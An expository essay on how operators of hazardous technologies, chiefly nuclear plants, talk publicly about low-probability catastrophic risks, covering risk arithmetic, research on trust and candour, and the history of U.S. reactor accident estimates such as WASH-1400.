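# Public acknowledgement of low-probability catastrophic risk, and why expert estimates do not settle public trust

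## What a tail risk is and what it means to acknowledge one

A tail risk is a harm that is very unlikely in any one year but catastrophic if it happens. The term comes from finance, where it means the chance of a price movement in the tail of the usual distribution, by convention more than three standard deviations from the current price. Outside finance, the standard example is a nuclear reactor meltdown.

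Operators and regulators of hazardous technologies must decide what to tell the public about accidents of this kind, even if they decide to say nothing. An operator may deny that the accident can happen, call the plant safe without elaborating, publish an estimate of the odds, or admit the danger and explain what the company is doing about it. Most of what researchers know about the effects of these choices comes from nuclear power, because engineers have estimated the odds of a reactor disaster since the 1950s and several disasters have since occurred. Vaccines and chemical plants offer comparisons, and since 2023 so have AI companies, some of whose leaders have warned the public about their own products.

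Acknowledgement is a public statement, by those responsible for a technology, that a catastrophe is possible. It may or may not include a numerical estimate. Mitigation is anything that makes the catastrophe less likely or less harmful, such as plant upgrades, evacuation plans and regulation. Much of the debate is about whether mitigation depends on acknowledgement. Even a good expert estimate cannot settle this, because it covers only how likely an accident is, not whether people want the plant or believe those who supply the estimate.

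### What multiplication loses

Engineers define risk as the probability of an event multiplied by its consequence, usually counted in deaths or money. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), a three-year effort to estimate the danger from reactors led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses both quantities and illustrates them with car crashes. One person's chance of dying in a crash was about 1 in 4,000 a year, which might affect how that person drives. Nationally, this meant about 55,000 deaths a year, which is the kind of figure a highway planner needs.

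Multiplying probability by harm makes unlike dangers comparable, but it also erases a difference that most people care about. Peter Sandman, an American risk-communication consultant, gives an extreme case in *Worst Case Scenarios* (2004). A technology with one chance in a million of killing ten million people has an expected death toll of ten, the same as a technology that is certain to kill ten. The first technology will probably kill no one but might kill ten million, so the expected toll of ten describes neither outcome.

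Sandman's other pair is closer to a real policy choice, though he made up the figures. Suppose 50 people a year die falling off roofs while installing or repairing solar panels. Suppose a nuclear plant producing the same electricity has a one in a hundred chance, over ten years, of wiping out a town of 50,000. The plant's expected toll is 500 deaths a decade, or 50 a year, so by the formula the two are equally risky. Sandman thinks any sane society would accept the solar panels far more readily than the plant, and that this preference is not a miscalculation. Deaths that happen all together damage a society more than the same number scattered across a country, and the prospect of them worries people who live nearby even if nothing happens.

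Some of the gap between experts and the public comes from misjudgement. In the Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Foresight review on the public understanding of risk* (2017), a panel of risk researchers described "probability neglect", in which a strong feeling about an outcome crowds out its likelihood, such as when people queue for lottery tickets because the jackpot is high. But the panel also listed considerations that technical analyses often leave out and that are hard to call errors, such as whether people can control their exposure and whether those who bear the danger share in the benefits. The public can also worry too little. In *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016), Sandman points out that people round a sufficiently remote catastrophe down to impossible and stop thinking about it.

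Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, also raised a technical objection to "probability times consequence", which they called misleading. They proposed that a risk is the full answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely that is, and what the consequences would be. The answer is a list of scenarios, each with its own probability and damage. From the list an analyst can draw a curve that gives, for every level of damage, the chance of damage at least that large. The product corresponds to the average of that curve, so two plants can have the same product even if only one of them has a long tail.

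In Kaplan and Garrick's shorthand, risk is hazard divided by safeguards, so adding safeguards reduces risk but never brings it to zero. They count awareness as a safeguard, since a driver who knows about a hole in the road around the corner is in less danger than one who does not. Because nobody can list every scenario, they also include a category for those the analysts have not thought of, which needs a probability like any other.

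They also distinguish probability from frequency. A frequency comes from counting repeated trials, while a probability, in their usage, is a degree of confidence expressed as a number. Being 0.632 confident of something means feeling about it as one would about drawing a ticket numbered 632 or lower from a well-mixed basket of 1,000. Odds for reactor disasters are mostly probabilities in this sense. There have been too few disasters to count, so engineers use probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the chances of component failures, human errors and outside events. An official who quotes such odds is giving a well-informed degree of belief, which an audience may easily mistake for a measurement.

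### From one reactor to all of them

Engineers state accident rates per reactor-year, which is one reactor operating for one year. A severe accident exceeds what the plant was designed to withstand and badly damages the core. At a rate of 1 severe accident in 20,000 reactor-years, a figure that goes back to Rasmussen's study, a single reactor has about a 0.15% chance, or 1 in 670, of a severe accident over 30 years.

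The world has about 440 reactors. In January 2026 the IAEA's *In Operation & Suspended Operation* (2026), a table kept by the International Atomic Energy Agency, had 415 in operation and 23 suspended. At 1 in 20,000 each, 440 reactors produce an expected 440 ÷ 20,000 = 0.022 severe accidents a year, roughly one every 45 years. Over 30 years the expected number is 0.66. That number is an average, though, and the more useful quantity is the chance of at least one accident. A reactor gets through one year unharmed with probability 1 − 1/20,000. For the industry to get through 30 years, this has to happen 13,200 times running, and 1 − 1/20,000 multiplied by itself 13,200 times is very nearly exp(−0.66), or 0.52. The chance of at least one severe accident is therefore

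1 − exp(−0.66) ≈ 0.48.

A risk that is tiny for any one plant is close to a coin toss for the industry.

The calculation assumes a constant fleet, a single rate for every reactor and independent accidents. Fleet size hardly matters, since the 417 reactors that the IAEA's *Age Distribution* (2026) showed in operation in July would give about 46.5%. Independence matters somewhat more, because one earthquake or flood can damage several reactors at a site. If meltdowns come in clusters, the same number of damaged cores means fewer separate accidents. The rate matters most. Alvin Weinberg, a former director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, reported that Rasmussen himself thought the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. The 30-year chance falls to about 6% at a rate of 1 in 200,000, while an accident is almost certain at 1 in 2,000.

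The coin toss is also about meltdowns that release radioactivity. Rasmussen estimated that most of these meltdowns would physically harm no member of the public. The study's worst case, with 3,300 immediate deaths and 45,000 extra cancers, had an estimated rate of once per billion reactor-years. Over the same 30 years, that is about a 1 in 76,000 chance for all the world's reactors together.

Weinberg's essay *Nuclear Energy*, published a few months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, used a version of this calculation to make a point about public confidence. At 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, a hundred reactors would have one serious release every 200 years, but ten thousand reactors, enough to make nuclear power the world's main source of energy, would have one every two years. Weinberg did not believe the public would keep trusting an energy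 system that caused even modest contamination that often, because television would show each accident to people everywhere. Weinberg compared this to air travel, where the Swedish engineer Bo Lindstrom had calculated around 1960 that if flying grew as expected and stayed exactly as safe per mile, there would be several serious crashes a day by 2000. Public confidence would collapse even though each passenger faced the same small risk as before. The prediction was never tested, because flying became much safer.

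### Four ways of speaking about the same plant

The figures 1 in 20,000 a year and 48% in 30 years describe the same situation, so even a truthful official has to choose how to describe the risk. Suppose the operator of one reactor has the 1 in 20,000 figure on file and meets the people who live nearby. The statements below are invented.

| Way of speaking | What the operator tells the neighbours |
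|---|---|
| Denial | "A meltdown cannot happen at this plant." |
| Reassurance | "This plant is safe and meets every national standard." |
| A number | "We put the chance of a severe accident at 1 in 20,000 a year." |
| Acknowledgement with mitigation | "A severe accident here is very unlikely, but it could happen and could cost you your homes, so we are adding backup pumps and will rehearse the evacuation with you in May." |

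In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, the denial is false however good the reactor is. It has long persisted anyway. Before the Fukushima accident of 2011, industry and government in Japan spread the belief that a severe accident could not happen there, which is known in Japanese as the "safety myth".

Reassurance leaves out the remaining risk, even if everything it says is true. In subtler cases, the risk is on the record but nobody notices it. Sandman, who read draft press releases for a living, describes reviewers who object to an alarming passage and then rephrase it so that it keeps the facts but no longer alarms anyone. At Three Mile Island, Nuclear Regulatory Commission officials feared (wrongly, as it turned out) that a hydrogen bubble might explode and cause a meltdown. They told reporters so in such technical language that the reporters took it for a denial. Engineers spoke more plainly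 to each other on the telephone, describing "a humongous amount of core damage".

A bare number has a similar problem. A figure such as 1 in 20,000 acknowledges the risk, since it is not zero, but a listener unfamiliar with reactor-years may learn nothing from it. Real statements also mix the types. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes an early one that combined a reassurance, a number and an admission of uncertainty. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated that the worst reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and destroy $7 billion of property. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then oversaw American reactors, called the probability "exceedingly low", around one in a million per reactor-year, and conceded that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

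In the last row of the table, Sandman advises speakers never to say "unlikely" without "awful", or the reverse, and to spend more time on reducing the risk than on measuring it. Combining candour with risk reduction makes sense as advice, but it makes the evidence harder to interpret. If neighbours trust an operator more after such a meeting, the cause may be either the candour or the pumps.

### Trust and acceptance

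Trust is the belief that an institution is competent and that its motives are honest. Acceptance is the willingness to live with a technology or use it. People often confuse the two, but a survey that asks about only one is poor evidence about the other. Someone may think the local plant's managers are capable and truthful and still want the plant closed, because a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing the town is too high however honest the managers are. Another person may think the managers are liars and accept the plant for the jobs. Rasmussen's team estimated the risk and left the question of what level was acceptable to "a broader segment of society".

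The two parts of trust can also change independently. Neighbours may regard a company's engineers as first-rate and its press office as dishonest, or a regulator as sincere but underqualified. Admitting a tail risk may push the two parts in opposite directions, because the admission is a sign of honesty but some listeners will also take it to mean that the operator is not fully in control.

### Three claims to test

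The case for acknowledgement combines three claims, which need different evidence.

The trust claim is that acknowledging a tail risk preserves trust, above all after something goes wrong. In Sandman's version, people reject advice most readily when they feel that an institution has been less than candid with them, and once the worst has happened, its ability to lead them depends on whether it had warned them. The claim would be weakened if institutions that had warned of an accident lost as much trust afterwards as those that had denied the risk, or if candour lowered trust at the start and trust never recovered. A fall in trust on the day of the announcement would not disprove the claim, because the promised benefit comes later. A single operator will probably never see that benefit. If the chance of a severe accident is 1 in 20,000 a year, a company that reassures its neighbours for 30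 years has about a 669 in 670 chance of never facing one that would expose it. The industry as a whole has roughly even odds of avoiding one over the same period. So even if the trust claim is true, each plant's managers may have little reason to act on it.

According to the public-support claim, people will not back mitigation of a risk that those in charge do not admit. Mitigation budgets have to be voted through, and evacuation plans depend on residents who know why they are rehearsing. Sandman accordingly allows an institution to keep quiet only if, among other conditions, it needs nobody's advice, cooperation or support. The claim would be weakened if citizens, convinced by critics or an accident abroad, for instance, had demanded and paid for protection while officials were still denying the danger. It would also be weakened by evidence that admission leaves support unchanged or lowers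 it. Sandman's own account allows for lower support, since he tells companies that discussing the worst case openly gives them a better chance of persuading neighbours to spend prevention money on likelier accidents.

The organisational claim is that an institution that denies a risk in public cannot properly reduce it in private. If awareness is a safeguard, as Kaplan and Garrick hold, a denial that staff believe, or dare not contradict, removes one. The Lloyd's Register Foundation's panel cites the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 as a case of an organisation whose procedures and hierarchy limited which views of a risk were acceptable. A presidential commission found that NASA's culture and decision-making had contributed to the accident. However, people can know about a risk and keep quiet about it in public. Weinberg wrote that before Three Mile Island the possibility of a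 meltdown was largely "the private knowledge of the nuclear and the antinuclear communities", and American engineers had by then spent years designing against it. An institution that denied the danger to the public and still upgraded its plants as fast and as thoroughly as its candid peers would refute the claim. A candid institution that did nothing would not refute it, because the claim is only that admission is necessary for mitigation.

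## Theories of why acknowledgement should build trust, and why it might backfire

The trust claim draws mostly on the work of Paul Slovic, an American psychologist who studies how people perceive risk. *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (Slovic, 1993) argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create, a claim known as the asymmetry principle. Events that destroy trust tend to be specific and easy to notice, such as a leak or a manager's lie. The good conduct that builds trust is mostly a plant running as it should day after day, which nobody reports. Distrust also reinforces itself, because people who distrust a company avoid the contact with it that might change their minds. Slovic saw the resulting conflicts as a side effect of American participatory democracy, made worse by technological and social changes, and not as a result of public ignorance.

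The principle is about trust in general, but it also gives institutions a reason to acknowledge risk. If losses of trust are large and gains are small, an institution should above all avoid events that cause large losses. One of the worst is an accident that the institution had called impossible. When a plant has such an accident, its neighbours learn both that the plant is dangerous and that they can't trust the operator's word. If the operator had warned them, they would learn only that the plant is dangerous.

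The same principle also gives a reason to keep quiet. An announcement that a meltdown is possible is itself bad news, so it should immediately destroy more trust than a lot of good conduct can later restore. The principle alone does not determine whether that early loss is larger than the loss the warning prevents. Later surveys have found the same imbalance. *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004) reports it in a British survey on genetically modified food and examines how far it depends on what people already believe.

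### A worked example

A calculation with invented figures shows how much difference a promise can make. Suppose 800 of 1,000 operators are trustworthy, so someone who knows nothing else about an operator should be 80% confident that it is trustworthy. A trustworthy operator states its accident risk correctly. An untrustworthy one has a 2% chance of an accident over the period, whatever risk it states.

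Suppose first that every operator has said the chance of an accident is 1 in 200, roughly equivalent to 1 in 20,000 a year over a century. The 800 trustworthy operators will have 4 accidents between them, and the 200 untrustworthy ones will also have 4. An accident is therefore equally likely to have come from either group, so belief that the operator is trustworthy falls from 80% to 50%.

Now suppose that every operator has promised one in a million. The expected number of accidents is 0.0008 among all the trustworthy operators and still 4 among the others, so if an operator has an accident, its promise was almost certainly false. This way of updating a belief on new evidence is called Bayes' rule.

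| What the operator had said | Belief after an accident | Belief after a period without one |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.02% | 80.3% |
| 1 in 200 | 50% | 80.2% |

The model produces Slovic's asymmetry without any psychological assumptions. An accident is strong evidence because trustworthy operators rarely have one, and a quiet period is weak evidence because nearly all operators have one. Weighted by how often each outcome occurs, belief averages exactly 80% in both rows, so in this model frankness does not increase trust overall. It lowers trust by about a tenth of a percentage point in quiet periods and keeps trust from vanishing after an accident, when an operator most needs people to follow its instructions.

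The drop to 0.02% depends on listeners taking the promise literally and not allowing for honest mistakes. If they think that one in ten trustworthy operators has miscalculated and actually runs a 2% risk, their belief that the operator is trustworthy falls after an accident to about 29% if it promised one in a million and 57% if it said 1 in 200. Listeners still trust the frank operator more, but by a much smaller margin.

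The model also starts both operators at 80%, so it leaves out any trust the franker message loses at the outset. Suppose hearing "1 in 200" immediately lowers belief to 60%. After an accident it falls to 27%, still far above the 0.02% for the operator that made the rosier promise. But the chance of an accident is only about 1.1%, and in the other 98.9% of cases the frank operator stays about 20 points behind for the whole period. The franker message could instead raise trust at the outset, because a dishonest operator would be more likely to choose the flattering figure, and listeners who realise this should think better of an operator that gives the worse one.

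Finally, the model covers only trust and says nothing about acceptance.

### The seesaw

In *Worst Case Scenarios*, Peter Sandman argues that a tail risk's high magnitude and low probability are logically compatible, but most people have trouble keeping both in mind because the first is a reason to take precautions and the second is a reason not to worry. People who are ambivalent tend to stress whichever one the speaker neglects, an effect Sandman calls the risk communication seesaw.

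Sandman's main example is the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's Risk Management Plan rule, which makes factories work out their worst possible accident and tell their neighbours about it. When managers insist that the accident is too unlikely to worry about, the neighbours usually insist on how terrible it would be, and the meeting often turns into a fight over how to cut a one-in-a-million risk to zero. Other managers hold up the map of the toxic plume and keep talking about how many people it could kill. After a stunned silence somebody asks, "But isn't that really unlikely?", and the others soon agree that it is. So Sandman advises speakers to emphasise the opposite of what they want the audience to emphasise. Once the audience has settled, the speaker can move towards the middle, hoping the audience will too.

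Sandman's account of the seesaw is based on meetings, and he is a consultant who sells advice on candour. He says the seesaw affects only ambivalent people and doesn't change how people see the risk if they are already furious or determined not to care. The effect, he adds, is mostly short-term.

A larger difficulty is that the seesaw can calm people without winning their support for mitigation. In Sandman's story, the neighbours end up telling the company to stop wasting everyone's time on such remote possibilities, and nobody asks for a backup pump. An official who wanted money for pumps would have to do the opposite and stress how unlikely the accident is, so that the audience replies that it would be awful. Sandman recommends this for officials who find the public too relaxed. Sandman also concedes that some speakers will find the technique too manipulative, but defends it as a way of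 getting people to see both sides of the truth. An audience that recognised the technique might not accept that defence.

### Telling the bad news first

Trial lawyers sometimes bring up a damaging fact about their own client before the other side can, a tactic that psychologists call "stealing thunder". Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993), in *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials*, tested it on mock jurors. In one of their two studies, 257 college students read or heard one of three versions of an assault trial, in which the damaging fact about the defendant was left out, raised by the prosecutor, or raised first by the defence. Raising it first reduced the damage, apparently because jurors then found the defence more credible. Dolnik, Case and Williams, in *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited*, found that the tactic worked even when the lawyer did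 not play the fact down.

Kipling Williams, who worked on both papers, told Purdue News that the tactic makes the speaker look honest, and that listeners also infer that news someone volunteers cannot be so bad. If an operator discloses a tail risk, the first effect supports the trust claim. The second counts against the public-support claim, because neighbours who decide that a danger must be minor since the company mentioned it have less reason to pay for protection against it.

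People who disclose their own wrongdoing gain a modest amount of trust. *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) reports six experiments with 1,573 people, mostly Canadian undergraduates. Participants read about either a politician whose team had taken money from a prohibited donor or a doctor who had failed to look after a patient properly. In the main experiment, they rated the politician's trustworthiness at 4.75 on a nine-point scale when he revealed the donation himself, and 3.76 when an oversight committee revealed it. The rating rose to 5.63 when he also explained why he was coming forward.

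Across all six experiments, confessing first had a correlation of 0.13 with perceived trustworthiness and only 0.08 with perceived expertise. Explaining the confession did not increase perceived expertise any further. Candour therefore mainly improves the part of trust that concerns honesty, but a reactor operator also needs people to believe it is competent.

Brian's case also differs from the operator's because he had already done something wrong, while an operator that admits a tail risk is describing something that will probably never happen. Brian would otherwise have been exposed by somebody else, whereas an operator can usually expect to stay silent without being exposed. The lower chance of exposure may help the operator gain trust, since Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues cite evidence that people give confessors more credit when discovery was unlikely. According to *Softening the blow*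 (2013), companies that already had a good reputation gained nothing by disclosing bad news themselves, though others gained considerably.

### When the worst case swamps the odds

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, made the best-known theoretical argument against telling the public about a worst case. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) bases the argument on probability neglect, the tendency of people to give little thought to likelihood when they feel strong emotion. Suppose an operator says that a severe accident is very unlikely but that people could lose their homes if one happened. If Sunstein is right, the neighbours will mainly take away that they could lose their homes.

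Sunstein's clearest evidence is an experiment by the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid a risk. The odds affected the answers far more when the risk was a $20 penalty than when it was a short, painful electric shock. The median answer for the penalty rose from $1 at a 1% chance to $18 at a 99% chance, while the median for the shock rose only from $7 to $10.

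Sunstein then asked 83 law students at the University of Chicago what they would pay to remove a cancer risk caused by arsenic in drinking water. Some were told that the risk was 1 in 1,000,000 and others that it was 1 in 100,000. The tenfold increase raised the average amount students would pay by 173% when the question simply mentioned cancer, and by 81% when it described the cancer in gruesome terms. This fits the theory, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

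On this theory, discussing a tiny risk can raise concern even if the discussion is mostly believable reassurance, because it helps people picture the harm. Sunstein therefore suggests that an official who wants to calm the public may do better to change the subject. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush encouraged Americans to fly by presenting it as patriotic and did not dwell on the low odds of another hijacking.

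One of the experiments behind this theory has failed to replicate. In the paper that reported the shock experiment, 70% of participants preferred a 1% chance of a kiss from a favourite film star to a 1% chance of $50, but only 35% preferred the kiss when they were certain to get what they chose. Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated this experiment with 7,218 people in *Many Labs 2* and found 47% and 51%, a small difference in the opposite direction. They did not retest the shock, and fear may work differently from pleasure, so the result casts doubt on the theory without refuting it.

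Sunstein also reports findings that make the effect of an announcement hard to predict. In one study, people heard that the chance of dying in an accident on a single car trip was 0.00000025, and 90% said that they would not wear a seatbelt. People seem to sort dangers into safe and unsafe, after which small differences in the odds matter little. An operator that publishes a very small number might therefore reassure its neighbours completely, or it might alert them to a danger they had never considered and lead them to see the plant as unsafe.

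Slovic holds that ordinary people have a "rival rationality" that takes account of things the experts' death counts omit. Sunstein accepts that these things matter but thinks most of the disagreement between the public and experts comes from neglect of probability, which he considers an error. Sunstein's view implies that an official who keeps quiet about a remote danger may be sparing people a mistake, while Slovic's implies that the official is deciding for them something they have a right to weigh themselves.

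Even if Sunstein is right, the argument is more about acceptance than trust, since it doesn't imply that neighbours would think the operator less honest. It also predicts that the public will demand more protection, which Sunstein regards as a problem but the public-support claim depends on. The trouble is the kind of protection people would demand, because they will pay much more to eliminate a risk than to reduce one by the same amount. Sandman illustrates this with two equally dangerous diseases and two vaccines, one that gives perfect protection against a single disease and one that is 50% effective against both. The vaccines save the same number of lives, but people will pay substantially more for the first. A backup pump is like the second vaccine because it leaves some risk, whereas closing the plant removes it.

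### Refusal and fatalism

Officials often worry that a candid warning will cause panic, but Sandman considers such panic "virtually unheard of" and suspects that they really fear disagreement. A company's neighbours may take the danger more seriously than the company would like and ask for precautions it does not want to pay for. Managers see this as a failure of communication, but it is the response that people who want more mitigation hope a warning will produce.

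A more serious objection is that acknowledgement may lead people to refuse measures that work only if they cooperate. In 2002 and 2003 the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention offered health care workers a smallpox vaccine, in case terrorists used the virus, and told them frankly that the side effects were rare but could be terrible. Few volunteered. Sandman thinks the agency explained the side effects well, but he attributes much of the refusal to how little workers generally heard about the other worst case, a smallpox attack on unprotected people. If he is right, frankness about one danger can push people away from a measure that protects them from another. A nuclear plant operator that describes a meltdown without describing the harm the alternatives to the plant would do risks the same result.

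Warnings may lead to fatalism rather than panic. Sandman argues that people who cannot bear their fear stop feeling it and go into denial. Women who are terrified of breast cancer may not check for lumps, and during the Cold War many people underestimated the chance of a nuclear exchange because they could not stand to think about it. A vivid warning could therefore make the most frightened listeners the least likely to prepare. Sandman suggests giving people something to do and, ideally, a choice of things. The argument is plausible, but Sandman's essay supports it with only a handful of examples.

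### Who gains from the warning

Many people who warn of disaster have something to gain from it. Sandman lists activists, insurance companies and competitors who tell customers what might go wrong with a rival's product. Public agencies can also gain from warnings when they want people to get vaccinated, and critics blamed American intelligence agencies for stressing the worst case about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion. According to Sandman, people say in surveys that activists exaggerate, but they do not much mind, just as they would rather have a smoke alarm that goes off too often than one that stays silent in a fire.

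People have a reason to believe a company that warns about its own plant, because it seems to be speaking against its own interest. That reason disappears once they can see how the company might benefit, for instance by protecting itself in court or by encouraging rules that smaller competitors cannot afford. *Weathering the crisis* (2016) supports this worry. In its experiment, disclosing a crisis first worked when participants were not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them.

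The charge's weak point is that it concerns the speaker's motives and not the danger. An insurer can profit from fear of floods and still be right about the flood risk. But trust includes a belief about motives, so listeners may reasonably conclude both that the risk is real and that the company is cynical. The warning has then informed them, but the company has still lost their trust. Spending money on safety answers the charge better than further statements would, because a company that only wanted to look responsible would have little reason to buy expensive safety equipment.

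### Why institutions keep quiet even if frankness pays

Suppose that frankness does protect trust after an accident. Most operators will never have the accident, and the costs of speaking arrive straight away.

Lawyers are often the first obstacle to acknowledging a risk. *How to tell the crisis* describes a well-established tension between an organisation's legal counsel and its crisis team, in which the organisation hesitates or says nothing because it fears the social and legal consequences of speaking. After an accident, a plaintiff can use an earlier admission to show that the company foresaw the harm. Sunstein expects jurors to care that the harm happened, not that it was unlikely, so having stated low odds may not help the company. Silence has legal risks too, since the company's private estimates may come out if there is a trial, but a public admission is on the record from the day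 the company makes it.

Admitting a risk also helps people who want the plant closed. Sandman warns companies that neighbours will find an offer to reduce the risk less comforting than the calculated risk justifies, and a proposal to shut the plant more comforting. The Tokyo Electric Power Company, which ran the Fukushima plant, later admitted that fear of a shutdown was among its motives.

Even neighbours who want the plant to stay open will ask what the company is doing about the danger, and the answer may be an expensive retrofit. Sandman's clients sometimes say that they cannot discuss a worst case because they have no remedy to propose. Often they have one but think the risk is too remote to justify the expense. Sandman replies that they should say so publicly and be ready to make concessions, which few managers will want to do. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found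 that most people would rather take a one-in-ten chance of losing $1,000 than lose $100 for certain. Sandman cites this to explain why the public resists paying for precautions, but it also applies to managers, since a retrofit is a certain loss and an accident is only a possible one.

Competition makes these problems worse. If one operator publishes a figure of 1 in 200 and the others simply call their plants safe, the frank operator looks the most dangerous, even if all the plants are identical. It can also lose some of the trust it earned, because an accident at the plant of a rival that disclosed nothing can damage trust in the entire industry. A rule that makes everyone disclose, like the one for American factories, removes the competitive disadvantage. However, an admission that the law requires is weaker evidence of honesty, so it may earn less trust than a voluntary one.

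Many organisations compromise by admitting the risk where few people will see it. Sandman describes companies that put a carefully worded warning in a technical report, then have a neighbour with no technical training ask about the alarming paragraph in Appendix H at the next public meeting. In 2004 many health officials thought the Chinese government had done something similar when it published its discovery of bird flu in pigs in a Chinese veterinary journal without telling the appropriate international agencies. Sandman thinks this may be the most damaging choice for a company with determined critics, because the information is available to them and they can still say that nobody told the public. Complete secrecy is also a gamble, but Sandman admits that it sometimes works.

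## Expert accident estimates and the accident record

Since the 1950s, experts have estimated the yearly odds of a reactor disaster at anywhere from 1 in 500 to 1 in 10 quadrillion. Reactors have now run long enough, and had enough meltdowns, to test some of these figures.

### How engineers calculate the odds

A probabilistic risk assessment starts from an initiating event, which is anything that disrupts the plant, such as a burst pipe. An event tree traces what could happen next. At each branch a safety system either works or fails, and some paths through the tree end in a melted core. Whole safety systems seldom fail, so analysts have few records of such failures. They therefore draw a fault tree for each system, which traces its failure back to possible causes that they do have records of, such as broken pumps, stuck valves and human mistakes.

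Take a plant with invented figures. A reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down, because its fuel goes on producing heat, and the cooling pumps need electricity. The plant loses power from the grid once in 20 years. It has two diesel generators, each of which fails to start one time in 50, so the fault tree puts the chance of both failing at 1/50 × 1/50, or 1 in 2,500. If both fail, the staff have a few hours of battery power in which to fix something, and one time in ten they don't manage it. The chance of a meltdown along this path is

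1/20 × 1/2,500 × 1/10 = 1 in 500,000 a year.

A full assessment adds up thousands of such paths.

The middle figure is right only if the two generators fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose that once in 10,000 years a flood brings down the power lines, disables both generators in their shared basement, and keeps the repair crew away. The separate probabilities can't be multiplied, because the flood causes all of these failures. The flood alone gives a meltdown chance of 1 in 10,000 a year, 50 times the figure above. Better generators would hardly help, because even if each failed only one time in 500, making a meltdown from unrelated failures a hundred times rarer, the total chance would still be about 1 in 10,000.

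Engineers have wrongly assumed that failures in real plants are independent. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, describes a 1966 assessment in which General Electric put its reactors' yearly chance of catastrophic failure at one in a million, because each of three major subsystems would fail only once in a hundred years. At Fukushima, the 2011 tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup diesel generators at once. If each generator had a one-in-ten chance of failing in a given year, independently of the rest, the odds of losing 12 in the same year would be about 1 in 100 billion.

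Analysts know about shared causes and can include the flood as a separate initiating event. But they have to think of it first and then estimate how often it happens, and nobody has 10,000 years of flood records. In *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?*, Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021) argue that the problem is more fundamental than missing data, because the standard calculation cannot account for the dependence between initiating events and the protections against them, and therefore gives results that are too low.

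### The odds Americans heard

The first official American odds came from polling experts rather than from any such method. WASH-740, the 1957 Brookhaven study, estimated 3,400 deaths in its worst case, in which a reactor lost its coolant and the emergency cooling and the containment building then both failed. The Atomic Energy Commission put the odds at one in a million. The death estimate made a stronger impression than the odds, and Time magazine later wrote that the study had probably turned more people against nuclear plants than any critic's argument.

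In 1964 Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked for an updated estimate of the worst possible reactor accident. The new estimate was worse because reactors had grown and held more radioactive material. Thomas Wellock, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, describes in the American Nuclear Society article how the Atomic Energy Commission tried to put it in context by estimating the probability of an accident. A contractor, Planning Research Corporation, could show only that a reactor would have a major accident at most once every 500 years. A second attempt, which relied partly on judgement, gave odds between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion a year. Even the highest of those odds implied only about one major accident in 100 million years of a reactor's operation. The staff judged the estimates useless, and the commission withheld the update until 1973, when it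 released the document after a lawyer for antinuclear groups threatened to sue. The document gave a worst case of perhaps 45,000 deaths.

By then the commission had hired Rasmussen to do the study properly. Stephen Hanauer, the adviser who recruited him, was unsure: "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Others at the commission were surer what it would find, and the general manager thought the new report would bury WASH-740. In May 1973, before he had done much of the fault-tree work, Rasmussen gave the commissioners a rough forecast. He put a core melt with serious health consequences at one in a million, and a worst case of 1,400 early deaths at one in 10 billion years.

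In *The Two Lies that Killed Nuclear Power*, the engineer Jack Devanney quotes an Associated Press story of 14 January 1974 in which Herbert Kouts, the commission's head of reactor safety, said that preliminary results suggested "there will never be a major accident in a nuclear power plant". Kouts put the odds of a major catastrophe at one in a billion to one in 10 billion years for a given reactor.

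Seven months later Rasmussen's team published its draft, which put the odds of a core melt at 1 in 17,000 a year. This did not strictly contradict Kouts, since most melts would harm nobody outside the plant, and the final study put its worst accident at one in a billion. But most newspaper readers would have assumed that "major accident" included a core melt. The draft also surprised experts, including Rasmussen, because it found that most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and failures with a shared cause, and comparatively little from the giant pipe break that designers had planned for.

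Critics thought even the new figure was far too optimistic. Gruss (1974) reported in *Union of Concerned Scientists Criticizes AEC Safety Report* that the Union and the Sierra Club told the commission in November 1974 that the accident risk in the early 1980s would be more than 400 times what the draft predicted. They may have counted the size of the harm as part of "risk." If they meant only how often cores would melt, they were forecasting more than two meltdowns a year among 100 American reactors, and they were wrong by much more than Rasmussen was.

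The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had by then taken over regulation, published the final *Reactor Safety Study*, usually called WASH-1400 by engineers, in October 1975. It estimated the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, but the executive summary's comparisons became better known. With 100 reactors running, the summary put the chance of an accident killing 1,000 or more people at one in a million a year, the same as the chance of a meteor striking an American population centre and killing 1,000.

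That comparison was misleading in two ways. It set a nuclear estimate that relied heavily on judgement beside hazards with long records, such as fires and air crashes. The charts also counted only deaths soon after an accident, so they left out cancer, which would cause most of the deaths from a large release. A footnote disclosed this omission. The summary also acknowledged that nobody could prove the team had thought of every accident, and it gave the probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five either way. James Ramey, an atomic energy commissioner, had asked for the comparisons in 1972 because he saw their value for public relations.

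Members of Congress complained, and in July 1977 the regulator appointed a review group that included Kouts and was led by Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The group reported in September 1978 that it could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty, partly because nobody could quantify shared causes of failure well. It called the executive summary a poor description of the study, and Lewis told the commissioners that the summary's purpose had been to persuade the public that reactors were safe. The group still praised the study as the most complete picture of reactor accidents available, and thought fault trees and event trees were the best tool for estimating accident probabilities, provided the data were good enough.

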